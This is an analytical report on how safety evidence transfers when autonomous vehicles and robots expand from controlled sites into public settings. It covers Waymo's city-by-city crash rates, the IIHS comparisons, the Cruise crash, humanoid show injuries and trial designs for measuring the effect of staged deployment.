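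The paper's example is a driverless vehicle that operates in the same city with the same software, first in winter and then in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that in each season the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 for the summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because the share of difficult scenarios, such as driving in rain or darkness, falls from 14% to 9%.

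With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, so 1,000 winter scenarios can substitute for about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot rule out that summer is worse.

The exchange rate of roughly eight to one depends on the 90%, which is a judgement. A smaller share of difficult scenarios supports that figure but is not enough to derive it, because summer hazards could be fewer but worse, such as low sun and more cyclists.

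Zhao and colleagues show how sensitive the result can be. A car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough to support their safety claim there. The table shows how many more miles it needs for the same claim in a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

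At 80% confidence, the second city needs more driving than the first did, because the assessor started with strong evidence that the car was safe in the first city but has only the comparison between the two for the second. If that confidence falls to 10% or less, then in the worst case no amount of driving in either city supports the claim. A very long clean record in the first city can even count against the second, because it may mean that the first city was unusually easy. The same mathematics applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

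A move from a closed to an open site usually breaks the premise. Unlike the change from winter to summer, which is favourable, removing a fence adds people, who often behave less predictably. Suppose a detector misses one in 100,000 trained workers in high-visibility vests and one in 1,000 visitors without them. Behind the fence it meets only workers. If visitors make up a tenth of the people in an open aisle, its average miss rate rises about elevenfold. If 20 people an hour also pass the robot, compared with one every four hours in the castings cell, the detector will miss people almost 900 times as often. A pilot behind the fence could run for decades without revealing this.

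An injury-free record behind a fence is partly evidence about the fence. The developer should therefore decide which evidence to reuse for each claim in the safety case, instead of carrying over the total hours.

### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who spoke about UL 4600, has a more fundamental objection to bootstrapping from exposure. Koopman's *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk summary, argues that using early accident-free testing to justify further testing puts other road users at undue risk. It makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to using phased deployment to show that a software update is safe. The accompanying slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that testing without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this.

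Bystanders might object to the 95% level. If 20 companies each accept a 5% risk of a fatal accident, about one of them should expect to kill someone. The companies gain the evidence and the revenue, while pedestrians who never agreed to take part bear the risk. A company can use the calculation to find how large that risk is, provided that its prior confidence is justified, but the calculation doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable.

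Bishop and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. Neither the system nor its use may change, unless the company can show that the change does not reduce safety. The pilot must be a fair sample of later operation, and a single vehicle cannot provide one for a whole region. The method suits the entire life of simple vehicles on controlled sites. For cars sold to the public, it suits only the early period, because a large enough fleet will eventually have accidents even if the cars are acceptably safe.

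Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that each update to a car's software, perhaps every week, may invalidate earlier experience, as may continual changes in the surroundings. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds changes to the vehicle's equipment and expansion into new areas. A factory can more easily freeze its software for twelve weeks and keep visitors out, so Koopman's objection is weaker inside a fence, but it applies fully once the factory removes the fence.

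Koopman suggests that bootstrapping on the safety case may be a better approach. One way is to check the safety case's predictions at each stage and expand only if they hold. In the castings cell, the prediction from tests was about eight jams a week, and the limit is 20. If the cell has 15 jams a week and nobody gets hurt, a developer who counts accident-free hours would carry on, but one who checks the safety case would stop to find out why the prediction was wrong while the fence still protects everyone.

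Zoox, an American robotaxi company, describes a similar process. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company adds up the predicted risks, and that it started with a small fleet and regularly compared the vehicles' performance with the predictions. Zoox has now driven three million miles and says this gives it quite high confidence in its analysis. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that Zoox also updates the safety case before any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or procedures, and checks that the total risk still meets its target.

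This handles updates better than a mileage total does, but the method and assumptions are the company's own, as Axios notes. Zoox published them three weeks after recalling its entire fleet. Three million miles are enough to check predictions about minor collisions, which happen fairly often, but far too few to check predictions about deaths. Even if nobody had died, the rule of three would show only that deaths occur less than once in a million miles, while human drivers in the United States average about one death per 100 million miles.

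## Did incident rates rise or fall as autonomous machines left controlled sites?

Waymo, the American robotaxi company with the largest published record, has kept its rate of injury crashes about 80% below that of human drivers while expanding to five cities with measured data. Its rate per mile has not clearly risen or fallen. For driverless trucks in mines, mobile robots in warehouses and humanoids in public places, the public evidence is mostly accident reports without the hours or miles of operation needed to tell whether rates rose or fell.

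### Mines and warehouses

A mine is closed to the public, but people still work in it. In August 2014, a driverless haul truck collided with a crewed water cart at a mine in Western Australia. Investigators can find the cause of such an accident, but calculating an accident rate also requires the trucks' operating hours, and comparing it requires the same figures for crewed trucks on similar roads. The comparison should count collisions as well as injuries, because a driverless truck has an empty cab and may injure fewer people even if it crashes just as often.

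OSHA injury reports for warehouses include mobile robots but not their hours of operation. Even with those hours, whether the incident rate rose or fell could depend on how exposure is measured. Suppose a warehouse removes the barriers around its robots, and encounters with people rise from 10 to 1,000 a day while collisions rise from one to ten a year. If the robots run the same hours as before, the collision rate is ten times higher per robot-hour but ten times lower per encounter. Workers are in more danger, even though the robots may have become better at avoiding them.

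### Waymo's crash rate as it added cities

Robotaxis are the best-measured case because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. On those miles they had about 180 crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, or 0.67 per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million, so its rate was 82% lower.

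The human rate comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to 74%.

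*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) provides an early baseline. Using data through October 2023, it reports 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's measured rate has barely changed since then, but the early figure is based on only about four crashes, so the true rate at that time could have been anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.4. The true rate might therefore have halved since then or more than quadrupled.

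The city figures to June 2026 are more informative. The table lists the cities in the order in which Waymo opened to the public.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (2020) | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco (2022) | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles (2023) | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
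| Austin (2024) | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta (2025) | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate does not rise steadily from its oldest city to its newest. The rate in Los Angeles is about 50% higher than in Phoenix, a gap probably too large to be due to chance. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could be half or twice that figure. The average for all five cities is a fifth higher than Phoenix's, so a company that started in Phoenix could see its overall rate rise by adding other cities, even if its cars became no worse in any of them.

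Cumulative totals also respond slowly to recent changes. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes for the period to December 2025, when it had driven 170.7 million miles. It drove another 100 million in the next six months. If the human benchmark did not change, the reduction on those newer miles must have been roughly 81% to 83% for the total to still round to 82%. Safety is therefore unlikely to have worsened markedly during this rapid growth, at least for injury crashes on ordinary streets.

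For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the reduction grew from 92% to 95% over the same six months. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes in all, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. This is strong evidence of a large difference, but not of an improvement since December. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it has the report, so some recent crashes may be missing from the count. The company says its cars have not yet driven enough to compare deaths separately.

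### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and those in which the automation was not engaged. They then judged which of the remaining 736 a person would normally have reported to the police. They coded a crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, for example, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left.

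Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own estimate. That agreement is the best reason to believe the company's main result, although both analyses use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

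The results differ more by city. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on few crashes. Waymo's larger reduction in San Francisco covers only injury crashes, and its benchmark reflects the dense districts where its taxis work. Teoh and colleagues used regional mileage, which may make human drivers look safer than they are in those districts. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests inconsistent standards for which crashes count as police-reportable may also contribute.

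Insurance claims provide a check that depends less on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general. They were 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, which is a fairer comparison. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

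The latest peer-reviewed comparison from Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the company's newer figures, about half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and the rate of these crashes is only 48% below the human benchmark. According to Streetsblog, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Many of the remaining front-to-rear crashes therefore probably involve someone else hitting a Waymo from behind, which better Waymo software can only partly prevent.

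### Freeways, floods and school buses

None of these rates includes freeways, where Waymo's expansion has gone worst. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones (*Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It later resumed them, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

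California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, citing repeated incursions into zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped public freeway rides in every market and continued testing with a specialist behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so an injury rate would not have included them.

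Incursions per construction zone would be a better measure. Waymo says its cars pass through such zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but that figure combines freeways and streets, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for freeways alone. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, such as running red lights. Waymo called these largely isolated. Whether hundreds is a high number depends on how often the cars handled the same situations without trouble.

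Other failures became visible as the service spread. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, excluded more roads with a high flood risk from the approved operating domain. NHTSA's notice estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect.

Austin's school district listed 19 times that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses. At least five came after the company said it had corrected the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one case a pupil was still in the road. These violations are consistent with Austin's low injury rate, because cars can illegally pass many school buses without hitting a child.

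### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact. The car then began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A human driver set off the first impact, but the dragging was the software's fault. Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. It was the wrong response with a person under the car, which the software had not ruled out.

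California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise halted its driverless service across the United States and recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because its early crash reports left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Someone who relied on those reports would have recorded a collision started by another driver and missed the dragging, which was the most important failure.

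It is unclear whether Cruise's crash rate had been rising. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving its cars, but could not calculate a rate because they had no mileage from the company. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless and human-driven cars, but the mix does not reveal the rate. If intersection crashes fall from 40% to 20% of a fleet's total while that total doubles, the number of intersection crashes stays the same and the combined number of all other crashes rises.

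### Applying public-health methods to incident counts

Epidemiologists often have to act on late, incomplete case counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) adapts epidemiological methods to AI incidents. It defines six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to incidents that are rare and under control. It then tries to identify which phase autonomous vehicles were in during each month from July 2014 to February 2025.

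The study's main source was the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents from the media. It contained 75 relevant incidents, and 57% of months had none. From 2019, the study could compare the database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. When each source was used separately to assign each month to a phase, the results matched in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

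Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in exposure, rather than growing danger, drove the number of incidents. Between December 2020 and November 2024, monthly media-reported incidents stayed roughly flat, while the number per million autonomous miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month. That decline is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.27).

The incidents and mileage used to calculate the rate don't match exactly either. The mileage is from California, while the incidents include a few from other states and some involving Teslas under human supervision. When interpreting the incidents, the researchers exclude Teslas and assume that a company rarely makes its cars more dangerous while the scope of deployment stays the same. That assumption is plausible, but it presupposes part of the answer. The study provides good evidence that raw media counts are a poor guide to risk, but it only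 weakly supports the claim that risk per mile fell.

### Humanoids among spectators

Most of the incidents with humanoids in public places have happened at shows. On 1 June 2026, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies it as a Unitree G1, the small humanoid in the Siemens study. The boy was not seriously hurt, and his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. According to the AI Incident Database, the robot performed near children without clear barriers.

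A worse accident had already happened at a science museum in Xiangyang on 12 November 2025, when a robot stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that the museum told the local press an employee was controlling the robot remotely and misjudged the safe distance. The accident is therefore poor evidence about autonomous decisions, but it shows how badly even a small humanoid can hurt a child.

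Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) reports that the robot was still rehearsing for a show that had not officially opened. The museum did have a trial phase, but it let a kindergarten class stand within the robot's reach, so the trial did not protect the children.

China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙* (2026) describes another case, from February 2026, in which a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator. In March, a dancing robot hit a child in the face at a shopping centre in Shaanxi, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). The OECD entry attributes the injury to an AI malfunction, but its software-written summary gives no technical finding to support this.

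Calculating a rate from four injuries in less than seven months requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of shows or, better, the number of spectators who come within a robot's reach. Analysts cited in Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) put worldwide humanoid installations at about 15,000 in 2025, more than 85% of them in China, but many of those robots never perform for an audience. China Newsweek cites a forecast that the country's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grows as fast, injuries could rise tenfold without any single show becoming more dangerous.

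Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. The press took more than nine months to report the museum accident. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. A count made in December 2026 will therefore probably omit some accidents from the summer.

The manager of one amusement park told China Newsweek that the industry has no common standard and that barriers, safety staff and age limits are all voluntary. Without a standard, nobody routinely collects exposure data either. Humanoid shows are the most open setting and have the poorest records, because they have spread without anything like California's permits or mileage reports.

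### Why the data can't isolate the effect of staging

Waymo expands in stages. In new cities it offers driverless rides to employees before the public, and it describes driverless freeway testing as the last step before offering freeway rides to customers (Waymo). Its injury rate stayed low as it expanded, but it is impossible to tell how many crashes the stages prevented, because nobody ran the same cars in similar cities without them. The low rate might be due more to good software, cautious driving or expensive sensors.

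The software also changed as the service grew. For example, the vehicles that Waymo recalled over flooding ran two generations of its driving system. If a new city makes driving 20% riskier and an update makes it 20% safer, the crash rate hardly changes, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the new city is no harder than the old ones. Waymo pools all software versions in most of its analyses because splitting the miles by version leaves too few crashes in each group.

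Changes to reporting rules can look like changes in safety. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. NHTSA then brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Only 22% of the earlier crashes in the IIHS study were serious enough for a police report, so excluding minor crashes could greatly reduce the count even if safety stayed the same. The rule change affects injury crashes less, which is a good reason to prefer them for comparisons over time.

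Companies also choose where to begin. Waymo opened first in Phoenix, where the human injury rate on the streets its taxis use is less than a third of San Francisco's. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same city only partly corrects for this. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. The company's main benchmark adjusts for location but not for the hour, so a service's crash rate may rise in a new city because it carries more passengers late at night.

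Failed programmes also drop out of the data. Cruise had nearly a third of the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study but no longer contributes data. An average over only the companies still operating in 2026 would understate the risk to the public in 2023. The same happens within a company that pauses freeway rides after a run of incidents, because the most troublesome setting stops producing data.

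Such pauses also complicate before-and-after comparisons. Suppose freeway incursions average two a month and vary by chance. A regulator is most likely to intervene after a month with six, and the next month will probably be better even if the company changes nothing. Abraham and colleagues describe a cycle in which incidents surge after a well-known crash and fall back within 6 to 12 months. Some of that decline may be due to regulators and engineers, and some to chance and fading media attention.

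### A study that could isolate it

Randomly ordered openings would solve part of the problem. A warehouse company with 24 similar buildings could draw lots to decide when each one lets its robots share the floor with people, with four buildings opening every two months. The buildings still waiting would show what happens over the same period without the change. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. They could estimate the effect with a model such as

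log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + building + month + software version + β × shared floor.

"Shared floor" is 1 after a building opens its floor and 0 before. The building term accounts for permanent differences between buildings, such as narrow aisles, and the month term accounts for anything that affects all buildings at once, such as the holiday rush or a new reporting rule. If β is 0.69, opening the floor doubles the incident rate. To separate the effect of a software update from the effect of opening the floor, the company would have to keep the software fixed or install new versions on a schedule unrelated to the openings.

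This trial measures the effect of opening the floor, but not the effect of staging. To study staging, the company would also have to vary the stages, for example by randomly assigning half of the buildings to four weeks of supervised operation and half to twelve. It should compare incidents from the first day of supervision to the end of the year, because a long supervised stage can cause accidents of its own. It should also record injuries from manual work that the robots would have replaced, since a longer delay allows more of these injuries.

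Injuries would be too rare to serve as the main outcome. Suppose robots in the twelve-week group come dangerously close to a person once in 1,000 hours, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting twice that rate in the four-week group. Each group would need about 24,500 robot-hours, with about 25 close approaches expected in the twelve-week group and 49 in the four-week group. Twelve buildings in each group, with one robot per building, could supply those hours in roughly six months if each robot ran 4,000 hours a year. If the outcome were an injury that happens once in a million hours, each group would need 24.5 million hours, or more than 6,000 robot-years. Differences between buildings would increase the hours needed for either outcome.

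An independent sensor should count the close approaches, because a robot that fails to detect a person will not record the event. Every building would also need the same safety channel and the same rule for stopping the trial. Randomly removing a safeguard that workers need would be unethical, but varying the length of a supervised stage is easier to justify when nobody knows which length is better.

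The same design would suit delivery robots. A city that plans to allow them on its pavements could choose the order of districts by lot and require operators to report distance, encounters and incidents from each district. Robotaxi companies could randomize the order of cities, but they have fewer to choose from. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless service in four cities (San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver). That is too few to balance differences in roads and weather by chance, though a random order would at least prevent the company from always starting with the easiest city.

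Simulation could separate the effect of the location from that of the software more cheaply. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an outside body test vehicles in simulated traffic where dangerous events happen more often than in reality. If the simulator makes a sudden cut-in 100 times as common, each resulting crash counts as one hundredth of a crash. A tester could run one frozen software version through traffic modelled on Phoenix and then on San Francisco, and attribute the difference in crash rates to the setting. The result would depend on how accurately each city was modelled. A simulator that lacks roadworks crews or police traffic breaks would have missed the problems that took Waymo off California's freeways.
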